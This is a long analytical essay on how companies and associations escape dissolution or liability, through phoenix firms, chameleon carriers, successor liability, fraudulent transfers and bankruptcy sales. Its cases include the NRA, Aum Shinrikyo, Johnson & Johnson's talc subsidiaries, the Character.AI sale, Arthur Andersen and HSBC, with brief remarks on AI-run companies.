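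The decision offers limited protection. Hale expressly declined to rule that an organisation facing dissolution can never use bankruptcy, and the NRA lost largely because of its own public statements and its secrecy towards its board. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb advised future filers to state a valid purpose consistently, let the board deliberate, and choose the court with care, because the test of good faith varies around the country. An organisation that took this advice and had some real debts would be harder to stop. The NRA pointed out in *NRA Moving Forward with Legal and Business Strategy* (2021) that it could still move to Texas without a bankruptcy.

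The NRA was trying to escape being dissolved in New York, but Justice Joel Cohen dismissed the dissolution claims in March 2022. New York's precedents require a "grave, substantial and continuing abuse" that injures the public, and Cohen found that the alleged misconduct had mainly injured the NRA and its own members. He thought removing the managers would deal with the misconduct, and that dissolution might also burden the free speech of millions of people who had done nothing wrong.

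The rest of the case went ahead. In 2024, jurors found LaPierre liable for $5.4 million. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Cohen then barred LaPierre from any paid post at the NRA for ten years but refused to appoint an outside monitor. The final judgment also changed how the NRA elects its board, according to the ABA Journal's *NRA must hire court-approved compliance consultant*. These remedies dealt with the people who had misused the NRA's charter without revoking it.

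### Aum Shinrikyo without its corporation

Members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement led by Shoko Asahara, released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The movement had been a registered religious corporation since 1989, which gave it tax advantages and let it own property in its own name. The Tokyo District Court ordered the corporation's dissolution in October 1995, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in January 1996.

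Aum argued that its dissolution violated its members' freedom of religion. The Supreme Court answered that dissolution removed only the legal person, so believers remained free to continue as an unincorporated group or to form a new one. The order was constitutional partly because the group could survive it. When a court dissolves an association's legal person, it may have to leave the group itself intact.

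The group lost its compound near Mount Fuji and most of its members, but it continued, supporting itself for several years by selling cheap computers. In 2000 police discovered that software firms connected with it had done work for Japan's Defence Agency. The group renamed itself Aleph the same year, and in 2007 a former spokesman left with a faction and founded a second group, Hikari no Wa.

Dissolution did not end the group's recruiting and fundraising, which Aleph continued with many of the same people and much of the same teaching. The mass killing did not resume, but dissolution had little to do with that, because police had arrested Asahara and the members who made the sarin before any court ended the corporation. Bankruptcy proceedings in 1996 stripped the old corporation of its assets for the benefit of victims, which probably hurt the group more than losing its legal status did.

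Japan later responded with a 1999 law that does not depend on incorporation. It allows the authorities to inspect a group whose members have committed indiscriminate mass murder if, for instance, the person behind the killings still has influence over it or its former officers still run it. Changing the group's name does not affect whether the law applies, but splitting the group can. In 2017 the Tokyo District Court held that Hikari no Wa, a splinter group, was no longer the same organisation for this purpose, but a higher court reversed the decision in 2019.

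### Chameleon carriers and the cost of phoenix companies

American trucking gives a better idea than these famous cases of how often businesses return, because every interstate carrier must register with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA). When the agency orders an unsafe firm off the road, the owner can apply again under another name, and officials call the new firm a chameleon carrier. In August 2008 a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed seventeen people. The bus's operator was the successor to a company that the agency had shut down weeks earlier. That month the agency began checking new bus companies and household movers for links to older firms.

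It did not check freight companies, and it had no count of chameleons. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explained in *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) that a true count would have meant investigating tens of thousands of applicants a year and taking some of them through a legal process. GAO instead made an estimate. It put the registration records into a standard format so that small spelling differences would not hide a match, then looked for new applicants whose details matched those of an older carrier. It kept the matches in which the older carrier had a motive to disappear, such as a history of safety violations.

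GAO used this method to identify 759 suspect applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010, an increase of about 50 percent, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. These applicants were three times as likely as other new carriers to have a severe crash. Between 2005 and 2010, their crashes killed 217 people and injured 3,561.

These firms had what GAO called "chameleon attributes", which do not prove evasion. A family that reorganises its business after a bad year could match on both counts, while an owner who changed every detail would not match at all. The crash rate is also less surprising than it looks, because the method selects firms with troubled predecessors. It shows that many dangerous operators were still dangerous after they re-registered, which is what matters for premise 2, but not that changing a name makes a driver more dangerous. However, a thousand suspects among tens of thousands of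 applicants is a small proportion, and the figures describe the industry as it was more than fifteen years ago.

GAO recommended screening every applicant. FMCSA's *Implementation of Methodology to Identify Chameleon Carriers* describes the tool the agency developed in response. The tool scores each applicant on its resemblance to earlier carriers, and a score of 1.5 or more marks a possible chameleon. A second score measures motive, based on events such as a bankruptcy or a crash that caused death or injury. The agency's task was harder than that of the auditors, who studied firms already in business and could link them by their commercial credit numbers, which new applicants often lack.

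In a 2018 report for the Australian tax office and two other agencies, the consultancy PwC estimated that potential illegal phoenix activity had a direct cost of between A$2.85 billion and A$5.13 billion in 2015–16. Unpaid suppliers lost between A$1.2 billion and A$3.2 billion of this, and most of the rest was unpaid tax. PwC's earlier estimate, published in 2012, was A$1.78 billion to A$3.19 billion. Both ranges are wide because the loss depends on which failed companies one counts as phoenixes, and courts had examined few of them. The estimates indicate how easily a business can move to a new company. But most of these companies were escaping ordinary debts, not a dissolution order, so the estimates are little help in judging how many businesses return after a court has ended them for wrongdoing.

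### When a new company inherits the old one's liabilities

A company that buys another's assets does not normally take on its debts. If it did, nobody would buy equipment from a firm in trouble. American courts recognise four main exceptions, which together make up the traditional law of successor liability:

- Express assumption applies when the buyer agreed to take on the liabilities. Courts sometimes infer an agreement from the buyer's conduct.
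- De facto merger applies when a sale was really a merger. Courts look for the same owners, managers, staff and premises, and for a seller that promptly closed down while the buyer paid the bills needed to keep the business running.
- Mere continuation applies when the buyer is the old company in a new form, with the same owners and directors, and only one company is left at the end.
- Fraud applies when the parties arranged the sale in order to escape the liabilities.

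Aleph is an example of the first. Unlike most phoenix companies, it agreed to take over its predecessor's debts. Under a 2000 agreement with Aum's bankruptcy trustee, which Japanese courts later enforced, it took over the compensation owed to victims.

A hypothetical metal-plating firm, Calder Plating, has poisoned its neighbours' wells and owes them $3 million. Changing the firm's name would not remove the debt, because a renamed company is the same legal person. Suppose the owners instead form a new company, Dale Finishing, with the same owners, directors and staff, sell it Calder's tanks and customer list, and close Calder. The neighbours can probably collect from Dale, because this is close to a textbook case of mere continuation.

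Next, the owners change as well. A stranger pays cash for the tanks, forms Dale, and keeps the managers and workers. Most courts would now not hold Dale liable, because both de facto merger and mere continuation usually require the old owners to keep a stake. Some courts may accept "substantial continuity" of the business instead, particularly in labour and environmental cases. If the buyer had paid with shares in Dale, the old owners would have kept a stake and the neighbours' case would be much stronger. Their case would also be strong if the buyer were a cousin secretly holding Dale for the old owners, but they would have to prove that arrangement.

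Finally, Dale replaces the managers and the workforce. Only an agreement or fraud could now make Dale liable. If the sale was honest, this result is sensible, because Dale is another plating firm with second-hand tanks, and the neighbours can claim the money it paid to Calder.

A genuine sale cost Calder's owners the future profits, and a new workforce had to learn the trade. The owners of an AI-run company could avoid having to train a replacement by installing a copy of the same agent in the next company. The management would then be identical even though no employee had moved, and a court could treat that as continuity of management. But if the new owners had no connection with the old ones, the claim would still fail under the usual ownership requirement.

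Even when successor liability applies, it mainly transfers debts to the new company. The neighbours can collect from Dale, but Dale can keep polluting unless the liabilities are large enough to ruin it. Regulators sometimes need a broader rule, and FMCSA issued one a month after GAO's trucking report, which included an appendix on the standards for successor liability. The rule allows the agency to order a reincarnated carrier off the road, or to merge its safety record with its predecessor's, after considering factors such as shared owners, addresses, vehicles and employees. The agency doesn't have to show that the new firm owes the old one's debts.

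### Bans, registers and replacement organisations

Phoenix companies depend on the same people returning, so many countries restrict those people. A British court can disqualify someone from running any company for between two and fifteen years, and Britain disqualifies roughly a thousand directors a year. When a British company goes into insolvent liquidation, its directors also can't reuse its name, or a similar one, for five years unless they get permission or another exception applies. A director who breaks this rule can become personally liable for the new company's debts. Australia's regulator can ban a director for up to five years if two of the director's companies have failed within seven years.

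There is little evidence that these bans work. The number of disqualifications measures how active the regulator is, not how many banned directors stay away, and a banned director can run a company through a spouse or an employee. Bans probably work best on people who value their public position. LaPierre could hardly have kept leading the NRA secretly, but the owner of a three-lorry haulage firm could easily run a new one in a brother's name.

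Ownership registers are meant to expose such arrangements. Since 2016 British companies have had to name the people who ultimately control them, but for years the registrar did not check this information. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 controllers listed as under the age of two. Britain made identity checks compulsory for new directors in November 2025. Australia gives each director a permanent identification number so that officials can follow one person through a series of failed companies, although in 2023 the government abandoned a computer project to modernise the underlying registers. The United States opened a national ownership register in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the country.

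Verifying identities on a register makes lying harder, but it can't detect a real person who has agreed to act as a front. This would be a particular problem with AI-run companies, because the register might correctly name a human owner who has never made a decision and omit the agent that makes all of them.

A few legal systems ban replacement organisations. France made it an offence to re-create certain dissolved organisations, and German law forbids substitutes for a banned association. But officials still have to identify the substitute. In 2002 Germany banned Al-Aqsa, a charity it accused of funding Hamas, but it did not ban the association it regarded as the replacement until 2005. In 2003 a Californian senator proposed a Corporate Three Strikes Act, which would have barred repeat offenders from incorporating or doing business in the state, but according to Noonan it never became law.

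### When a return succeeds

A dissolved business can return most easily when a new identity is cheap and nobody connects it with the old one. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this for their study *Global Shell Games* by posing as consultants who wanted an anonymous company. They sent more than 7,000 emails to company-formation firms in over 180 countries. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it did not ask for any. Someone whose company a court had just dissolved could have used the same firms.

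Companies can also survive dissolution more easily when they can choose among jurisdictions. Standard Oil needed only one willing state, New Jersey, and the NRA had the support of Texas. Noonan considered having Congress pay the states to accept federal charter revocation, but rejected the idea because a single "sanctuary state" that refused the money would defeat the scheme. Delaware, which then earned more than $700 million a year from company fees, would have had good reason to refuse. The same reasoning applies between countries, which have no equivalent of Congress to override one that refuses.

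The business must also be able to move. Officials can keep watching a refinery or a plating works after its name changes, because the site stays where it is. A lorry can be renamed overnight, and a business that consists of software, a bank account and a customer list may leave no site for an inspector to visit. But its customers still need to find it again, and this can expose the new company. Much of an old business's value lies in its telephone number, address and reputation, and investigators use the first two, among other details, to connect a chameleon carrier with its predecessor. An owner who abandons all three is harder to catch but has to start almost from nothing.

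## Moving assets out before the company is ended

Winding up can distribute only what a company still owns. If the owners take the valuable things out first, a court may dissolve a company that has nothing left for its victims, while the business carries on elsewhere with the same equipment and money. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay what a court may order. Moving assets out can make Premise 2 fail even if nobody registers a phoenix company, because the assets may have gone to a firm that has existed for years.

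### How assets leave

The simplest method is to pay the owners. A company can declare a dividend, buy back its own shares or pay its parent a management fee. Delaware limits dividends, mainly to the surplus of assets over debts and stated capital. Directors who knowingly or carelessly exceed the limit are personally liable for six years. But owners can take out a great deal before the debts become obvious. Members of the Sackler family took about $11 billion out of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, in roughly the decade before it went bankrupt in 2019, though much of that went to taxes.

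A company can also sell its assets to an affiliate (another company under the same control) for too low a price or for a promise the affiliate never keeps. A company that sells its factory this way often rents it back, so customers and staff notice no change.

For patents, brands and software, the owners can instead have the company grant an affiliate a permanent licence while the company keeps the title. If a creditor later seizes the title, the affiliate can still use the assets for free.

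Owners can also leave the assets where they are and move the debts. Since 1989 Texas has let a company divide itself in two and choose which part receives each asset and liability. Finally, a company can sell its business in bankruptcy under section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a judge transfer the assets free of old claims. This method is the hardest to call an abuse, because the sale is public and the price goes to the creditors.

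### Fraudulent transfers

An English statute of 1571 voided transfers meant to cheat creditors. In 1601 the court of Star Chamber applied it to a debtor named Pierce, who had secretly given all his goods to one creditor while another was suing him. The goods included sheep, which Pierce kept, sheared and marked as his own. The judges treated the secrecy and the continued possession as signs of fraud, and American courts still look for both.

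Nearly every US state has adopted some version of a uniform act on fraudulent transfers, and federal bankruptcy law has similar rules. Under these laws, a court can undo a transfer that the debtor made with actual intent to "hinder, delay, or defraud" a creditor. Few debtors admit to this intent, so judges infer it from circumstances such as whether the recipient was an insider and whether someone had just threatened to sue. A court can also undo a transfer, whatever the debtor's motive, if the debtor received less than reasonably equivalent value and was insolvent, became insolvent as a result, or kept too little to run its business.

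Creditors generally have four years to sue under state law. If they rely on actual intent, they can also sue up to a year after they could reasonably have discovered the transfer, if that is later. The Bankruptcy Code's rule covers only transfers made in the two years before the filing, but the trustee can usually use the longer state period. A court can make the recipient return the property or pay its value, and it can freeze whatever remains. A recipient who paid a fair price in good faith keeps the property.

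Suppose a chemical company has assets of $100 million and owes $80 million to people it has poisoned. It pays $70 million to its owners, and a court then dissolves it. The victims share the remaining $30 million, or 37.5 cents per dollar owed. If a court undoes the payment, the owners must give back $50 million. The victims then receive their full $80 million, and the owners keep $20 million, which is what they would have had without the payment. Many such cases settle. If the owners return $25 million and the victims' lawyers take $5 million of it, the victims share $50 million, or 62.5 cents per dollar owed, and the owners keep $45 million.

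Apart from their legal costs, the owners never end up with less than $20 million. The ordinary civil remedy only puts the parties back where they were, so it does little to deter people from taking the money. Prosecutors can, however, charge people who conceal assets from a bankruptcy court.

The example also assumes that the victims' claims were certain when the company moved the money out. Courts value a disputed debt by multiplying it by the chance that the debtor will have to pay it. If the claims had a one-in-four chance of success at the time, they would count as $20 million, and a company with $30 million left would look solvent. The victims would then have to prove intent, or show that the company had kept too little to operate.

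Lawsuits to recover transferred assets can succeed even when part of the transfer falls outside the time limit. The oil company Kerr-McGee moved its profitable oil and gas business into a new parent and left a chemicals subsidiary, Tronox, with decades of pollution liabilities. Tronox went bankrupt in 2009. Part of the transfer took place in 2002, outside the four-year limit for challenging it, but the judge treated the steps as a single scheme that ended when Kerr-McGee spun Tronox off. In 2014 Anadarko, which had bought Kerr-McGee, settled for $5.15 billion. Recovery took five years even though the defendant was large, solvent and easy to find.

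Managers can also make an emptied company hard to sue. A Delaware corporation that stops paying its annual tax becomes void, and according to Lapinski's *Void Corporations* (2026), a void corporation can neither sue nor be sued. Its former directors can revive it, but those who emptied it have no reason to. In a 2019 case, a minority shareholder wanted to revive a company and pursue litigation but could not, because no directors were available. A receiver can bring the company's claims, though Lapinski notes that the receiver may decide not to. Creditors who can show a fraudulent transfer can usually sue the recipient directly.

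None of these rules helps when a company had few assets from the start, because there is no transfer to undo. In the 1960s a New York taxi owner divided a fleet among ten corporations, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. When one cab injured a pedestrian, the state's highest court held in 1966 that this arrangement alone did not make the owner personally liable. The founders of an AI-run company could likewise give it a few thousand dollars and a rented model, and regularly withdraw its earnings while it was solvent.

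Software also complicates the test of actual intent. Courts attribute an officer's intent to the company, but no court seems to have decided whose intent counts when an AI agent makes a transfer on its own initiative. The second test would apply unchanged, because it depends only on value and solvency. Creditors might still struggle to trace the money, because an agent with access to the company's bank account could split $70 million into thousands of payments within minutes.

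### Johnson & Johnson's attempts to split off its talc liabilities

Johnson & Johnson sold talcum powder for more than a century. Tens of thousands of people claim the powder gave them cancer, and many of them blame asbestos in the talc. The company denies this. In 2018 a Missouri jury awarded 22 women $4.69 billion. An appeals court later cut the award to about $2.1 billion.

On 12 October 2021 the subsidiary responsible for the powder split in two under Texas law. One company kept the consumer business. The other, LTL Management, received the talc claims, about $6 million in cash, a small royalty business and a funding agreement. Two days later LTL filed for bankruptcy, which halted some 38,000 lawsuits.

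The funding agreement let LTL draw on Johnson & Johnson and the consumer business for up to about $61.5 billion. The group could therefore answer any charge of fraudulent transfer, since claimants could still reach the money. But in January 2023 a federal appeals court ordered LTL's bankruptcy case dismissed, because a company with that much funding was not in financial distress. LTL filed again in April, about two hours after the first case formally ended, with a less generous agreement. A judge dismissed that case in July because LTL was still not in distress. The more funding a group provides to avoid a charge of fraudulent transfer, the harder it is to show that the new company needs bankruptcy.

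The third attempt, in Texas, used a subsidiary called Red River Talc and proposed a settlement of about $9 billion, on which claimants had already voted. Judge Christopher Lopez rejected it in March 2025 because lawyers had cast many of the votes without valid authority from their clients, and because the plan would have released Johnson & Johnson and other companies from claims without every claimant's consent. The US Supreme Court had ruled out such releases in 2024, in a case about Purdue and the Sacklers.

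Johnson & Johnson did not appeal and went back to contesting the claims in the ordinary courts. In October 2025 a Los Angeles jury awarded $966 million to one woman's family, and in December a Baltimore jury awarded another woman more than $1.5 billion. The company said it would appeal, and judges often reduce awards of this size.

Johnson & Johnson had argued that a single settlement would pay more people sooner than jury trials, in which a few plaintiffs win large awards and many win nothing. That is a reasonable argument for settling, but a weaker one for letting a solvent company impose the terms through bankruptcy. The bankruptcy attempts failed, but they delayed nearly all talc trials for most of two years, and some claimants died in the meantime. The judges also did not hold that dividing a company in this way is unlawful. Georgia-Pacific, a paper and building-products company, did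 the same with its asbestos claims in 2017, and eight years later the bankruptcy of the resulting company, Bestwall, had still not produced a settlement.

### Sales free of old claims

In a section 363 sale, the bankrupt company usually begins by finding a "stalking horse", a bidder whose offer sets the minimum price. The judge approves rules for the auction, other bidders compete, and creditors and regulators can object at a hearing. If the judge finds that the company has a sound business reason to sell and that the buyer acted in good faith, the buyer takes the assets and the old claims attach to the sale proceeds instead. The judge often rules out successor liability in the sale order as well. The old company then distributes the money and closes.

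Without such an order, buyers would pay less for fear of old lawsuits, and the creditors would have less to share. But with one, people whose injuries come to light after the money is gone may get nothing. General Motors sold its main business to a new company in 2009, about 40 days after filing for bankruptcy. Five years later the new company recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch, which it eventually linked to 124 deaths. In 2016 a federal appeals court let many of the car owners sue the new company over the old one's conduct, because they had not received proper notice of the sale. Victims who did receive notice would have had a much harder case. A sale order does not protect the buyer from liability for its own later conduct.

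### What an AI firm has to move

The assets of an AI firm differ in whether a court can take them and in whether taking them achieves anything.

| Asset | Can a court seize it? | Can someone copy it while the original stays put? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, if the company owns them and the court can find the file | Yes, exactly |
| Computing contracts | Only the company's rights under them, which it may need the supplier's consent to transfer | No, though the owners can sign a new contract |
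| Training data and chat records | Yes, subject to licences and privacy promises | Yes |
| Staff | No | No, but they take what they know with them |
| User accounts | Yes, as records | The records can be copied, but not the users' habit of coming back |

Fraudulent transfer law assumes that a debtor who transfers property no longer has it. The current uniform act counts a licence as a transfer, so a court could undo a free licence of the weights to an affiliate. An unrecorded copy may not count, since the company has given up nothing. Suppose a buyer would pay $40 million for the weights if no one else could use them, but only $10 million once a rival has a copy. Creditors who seized the original would then get $10 million. They would have to pursue whoever took the copy for the other $30 million, perhaps under trade-secret law, and the copy could keep running in the meantime.

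Many firms that sell AI products own much less than this. In *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, a February 2026 article for insolvency lawyers, Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues describe firms that have adapted someone else's model and firms that only pay to use a model on its developer's computers. Bankruptcy does not expand these firms' rights. A firm with only an access contract may be unable to sell even that without the developer's consent, so Chafetz and colleagues warn that such companies may have little to sell in bankruptcy.

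An AI-run company could easily be in the same position, since its agent can work on a rented model. A receiver would find little of value. Without having moved anything out in advance, the owners could open another account with the same developer, copy over the agent's instructions and memory, and resume for the price of a subscription.

### The sale of Character.AI

In 2021, former Google researchers founded Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Three years later, Google hired the founders back and paid $2.7 billion to license the technology (AiSeek, *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney*, 2026). Families then sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had driven their children to self-harm or suicide. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) describes the case of Sewell Setzer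 III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot. In 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, and early in 2026 it settled several of the lawsuits. State investigations and other private suits continued.

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. It put its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each. It had already agreed terms with Disney, which offered $20 million for certain of the company's legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of its technology.

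Disney had also hired Character.AI's former chief executive. 杨 (2026), in *Character.AI绝大部分员工有望被迪士尼雇佣，前三年总计可获 1.8 亿美元薪酬*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says that Disney agreed to hire more than 60 of about 86 employees, with pay of some $180 million over three years and a further $30 million in retention bonuses. Disney was therefore willing to spend about ten times as much on the staff as on the licence. Most of that is ordinary pay for future work and should not be treated as money diverted from creditors. But because a company does not own its employees, whatever a rival pays for a working team goes to the team, and the company's victims have no claim to it.

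Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general notified the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy. This was not yet a formal objection (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Later that month, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data. At a hearing on 30 October, the judge indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the rules for the sale. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that the standard contract the company filed for bidders on 5 November included none of the nine conditions. The contract offered the assets "as is" and left any privacy protections to be set elsewhere, such as in the judge's order.

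On 14 November the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before, as the opening bidder for the app and its user data, at $10 million. The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but Dupré reports that the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid, and the backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. A phoenix can also look like a new company with an unknown owner, so the judge's condition was a useful safeguard, although the disclosure revealed no link to the old owners.

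By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. The chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered by minors. The states argued that the company had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). They also objected that the buyer would have no duty to honour deletion requests (Duncan 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). They separately opposed the Disney licence.

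Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company listed what the buyer would get, including the brand, the website, the apps and the AI models. Adult users' accounts and chat histories would move with the platform so that those users could continue without interruption. Accounts registered to under-18s and their data would not pass to the buyer, and the company did not say in the announcement whether it would delete them. Disney would get its licence and the legal claims for $20 million. The judge was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them at the end of the month.

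According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asked to sell its assets free of old claims "to the fullest extent" that section 363 allows. If the judge agrees, people with claims over past harm will generally be able to collect only from what remains in the old company, mainly the sale money. The two bids total just over $52 million. Before bankruptcy costs, that would roughly cover the company's lowest estimate of its liabilities and about half of its highest.

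There is no sign that the sale was an evasion. The company offered its assets at a public auction, the price of the app more than tripled, and the money goes to creditors. The states' complaint was about privacy and child safety, not hidden assets. But the case shows that an AI company can end with little disruption to its product. If a court had dissolved the company for harming children and the same sale had followed, the product would still have kept its models, brand and adult users. The sale would then have defeated the dissolution if the new owner let children back into the kind of conversation that led to the lawsuits. Leaving children's old accounts behind makes that less likely, although a child may still be able to open a new one with a false date of birth.

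## Companies judged too important to close

A company can also escape dissolution because nobody asks a court for it. Officials may have the power and the evidence but decide that closing the company would hurt the public more than leaving it open. Premise 3, that the state will end a company when warranted, can then fail even if nobody moves assets or registers a phoenix company.

### When the threat of closure is credible

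Suppose an authority closes a company only if the harm from future misconduct that closure would prevent, H, is greater than the disruption it would cause innocent people, D. These people might lose things such as wages, savings or a service they rely on.

A small firm that sells fake medicines will do $5 million of harm over the next two years if it stays open. Closing it would cost its staff and honest suppliers $1 million, so the authority closes it. A dominant firm handles card payments for half the country's shops and knowingly serves fraudsters, who will steal $2 billion over the same two years, 400 times the harm done by the small firm. But if the dominant firm closed, shops would lose $1 billion a day for the 30 days it took them to find another supplier. The authority leaves it open because closing it would cost the shops $30 billion.

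The owners can make the same calculation. If the medicine sellers stand to lose $3 million and put the chance of closure at one in two, their expected loss is $1.5 million. The payment firm's owners stand to lose $50 billion, but if they put the chance at one in a thousand, their expected loss is only $50 million, which the fraudsters' fees might cover. They can also raise D by buying their main rival or making their software harder to replace.

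This model is too simple in at least two ways. Closing one large firm may make others take the threat of closure seriously, and an authority that counted this benefit might accept more disruption. But the officials who would have to answer for the disruption may leave office before the benefit appears. The harm and the disruption can also fall on different people, as in Noonan's example of BP, whose American subsidiary held a Maryland charter but did its damage in other states.

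The authority must also estimate D before it acts, and it has few precedents. For twenty years American prosecutors have relied heavily on one, the case of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen.

### The end of Arthur Andersen

In 2001 Andersen was one of five firms that audited nearly all large American public companies. One of its biggest clients, the energy company Enron, announced heavy losses that October, and the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), began asking questions. On 23 October Andersen's Enron team started shredding documents and deleting files. The team stopped on 9 November, a day after the SEC's subpoena arrived.

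Andersen had been in trouble before, as Brickey (2003) recounts in *Andersen's Fall from Grace*. In 1996 it settled federal fraud charges over a property company through a deferred prosecution agreement. In June 2001 it paid a $7 million fine for misleading audits of the refuse company Waste Management, and a court ordered it not to break securities law again. The SEC suspended four partners. Andersen had already promoted one of them to manage the firm's legal risks, and that partner had devised the document policy that the Enron team invoked.

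A felony conviction would bar Andersen from auditing public companies unless the SEC waived the rule. Its lawyers called an indictment a death sentence and asked for another deferral. Two accounts of the talks differ, but in both Andersen turned down terms that might have saved it. Brickey writes that the talks failed mainly because Andersen would not admit wrongdoing as a firm and wanted a shorter probation. Samuel Buell, one of the three prosecutors who tried the case, recalls that the government offered a deferral before and after the indictment, but that Andersen insisted on being cleared. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability and the Rise of Deferred* quotes this account from Buell's 2016 book.

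Prosecutors indicted Andersen in March 2002, and in June a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. Ainslie's *Indicting corporations revisited* gives the sentence as a $500,000 fine and five years' probation, but by then the punishment hardly mattered. The firm stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. Its American workforce had shrunk from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000, most of them employed to collect debts, cancel leases and defend lawsuits. Many of those who left followed their clients to rival firms, so the usual claim that 28,000 people lost their jobs exaggerates the lasting damage.

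In May 2005 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) explains that the trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful, and had let them convict without connecting the shredding to any particular proceeding the firm had in mind. The justices did not find Andersen innocent, and their ruling could not bring back its clients. A company that a court dissolves before its appeals are over could be in the same position.

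It is less certain than the usual story suggests that the prosecution destroyed Andersen. Brickey concludes that "the government did not bring Andersen down". Some clients began leaving in January, before there was serious talk of charges, and clients such as Delta, FedEx and Merck had left before the indictment became public. Even without an indictment, the firm expected to lose up to a quarter of its American revenue. A firm can survive a loss of that size, but the prosecution probably made the crisis fatal, because an auditor can hardly survive losing the right to audit.

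### Deferred prosecution and Markoff's study

Prosecutors already had an alternative to conviction. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they file a charge but suspend it. The company pays a fine, promises reforms and sometimes accepts an outside monitor. *Soft on Corporate Crime*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, explains that prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps to the terms, usually for two or three years. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charge.

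Since 1999, Justice Department guidance had let prosecutors weigh the harm to innocent employees and shareholders, and they gave this factor much more weight after Andersen's collapse. *Does Conviction Matter?*, by Alexander and Arlen, describes a policy that encourages prosecutors to use deferred prosecution agreements for publicly held firms. In 2005 the accounting firm KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters and paid $456 million under one of these agreements. Andersen's collapse had reduced the number of large accounting firms to four, and losing another would have left some big companies with almost no choice of auditor.

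Gabriel Markoff noticed that nobody had checked what usually happens to convicted companies. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2012), he used a public database of corporate convictions and found that no publicly traded company failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. According to figures from a draft, reported in Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, 36 of 51 convicted companies were still trading on the same exchange under the same name, and 11 had merged or been bought on favourable terms. The other four had failed, but for reasons Markoff judged unrelated to their convictions.

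This is the best evidence against the lesson that prosecutors drew from Andersen, but the sample was small and not random. Even in a random sample of 51 companies, finding no failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Prosecutors chose whom to convict and gave deferrals to many of the companies they considered fragile, so the companies most likely to collapse may never have entered the data. Andersen itself was a partnership and was not in the sample.

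Markoff accepts, as an exception, that a conviction might destroy a company if it threatened the core business, as happened to an auditor that could no longer audit. Markoff would keep deferred prosecution for such cases. Buell, who defends the decision to indict Andersen, thinks prosecutors must sometimes accept the damage even then, because otherwise companies would face "no credible risk of criminal liability". In the model's terms, Markoff thinks prosecutors overestimate D, while Buell thinks they should also count the effect on other firms.

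Markoff's finding also concerns conviction, which most companies can survive, whereas dissolution is meant to end the company. The finding gives prosecutors less reason to fear charging a large company, but they can learn little from it about the disruption that dissolving one would cause.

### HSBC and the risk to its charter

HSBC, based in London, is one of the world's largest banks. Between 2006 and 2009 its American subsidiary failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican business. Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the subsidiary. The group had also processed about $660 million in forbidden payments for customers in countries under American sanctions, including Iran and Sudan, and had removed identifying details from payment messages. In December 2012 HSBC admitted these violations, signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement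 and agreed to pay about $1.92 billion. Prosecutors charged none of its employees.

*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, traces the decision through internal Treasury emails. By early September 2012 the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended seeking a guilty plea. British regulators, who had joined the weekly calls between the agencies, were alarmed. On 10 September George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, warned the chairman of the Federal Reserve in a letter that prosecuting such a bank could spread panic through the financial system.

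On the next day's call, the regulator of American national banks explained that if HSBC pleaded guilty, the regulator's head would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking the bank's US charter. The British regulators answered that even the threat of revocation could cause "a global financial disaster". In November Attorney General Eric Holder joined a meeting at which the Justice Department told HSBC's executives it would offer to defer prosecution. The offer was supposedly final, but HSBC negotiated for another month. Under the first draft, executives who received a failing score for legal compliance would lose their entire bonus, while the final version said only that senior executives could lose it.

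The power to revoke the charter therefore seems to have protected HSBC. Prosecutors could not seek a conviction, the ordinary punishment, without risking revocation. If a conviction had not carried that risk, they might have found a guilty plea easier to accept.

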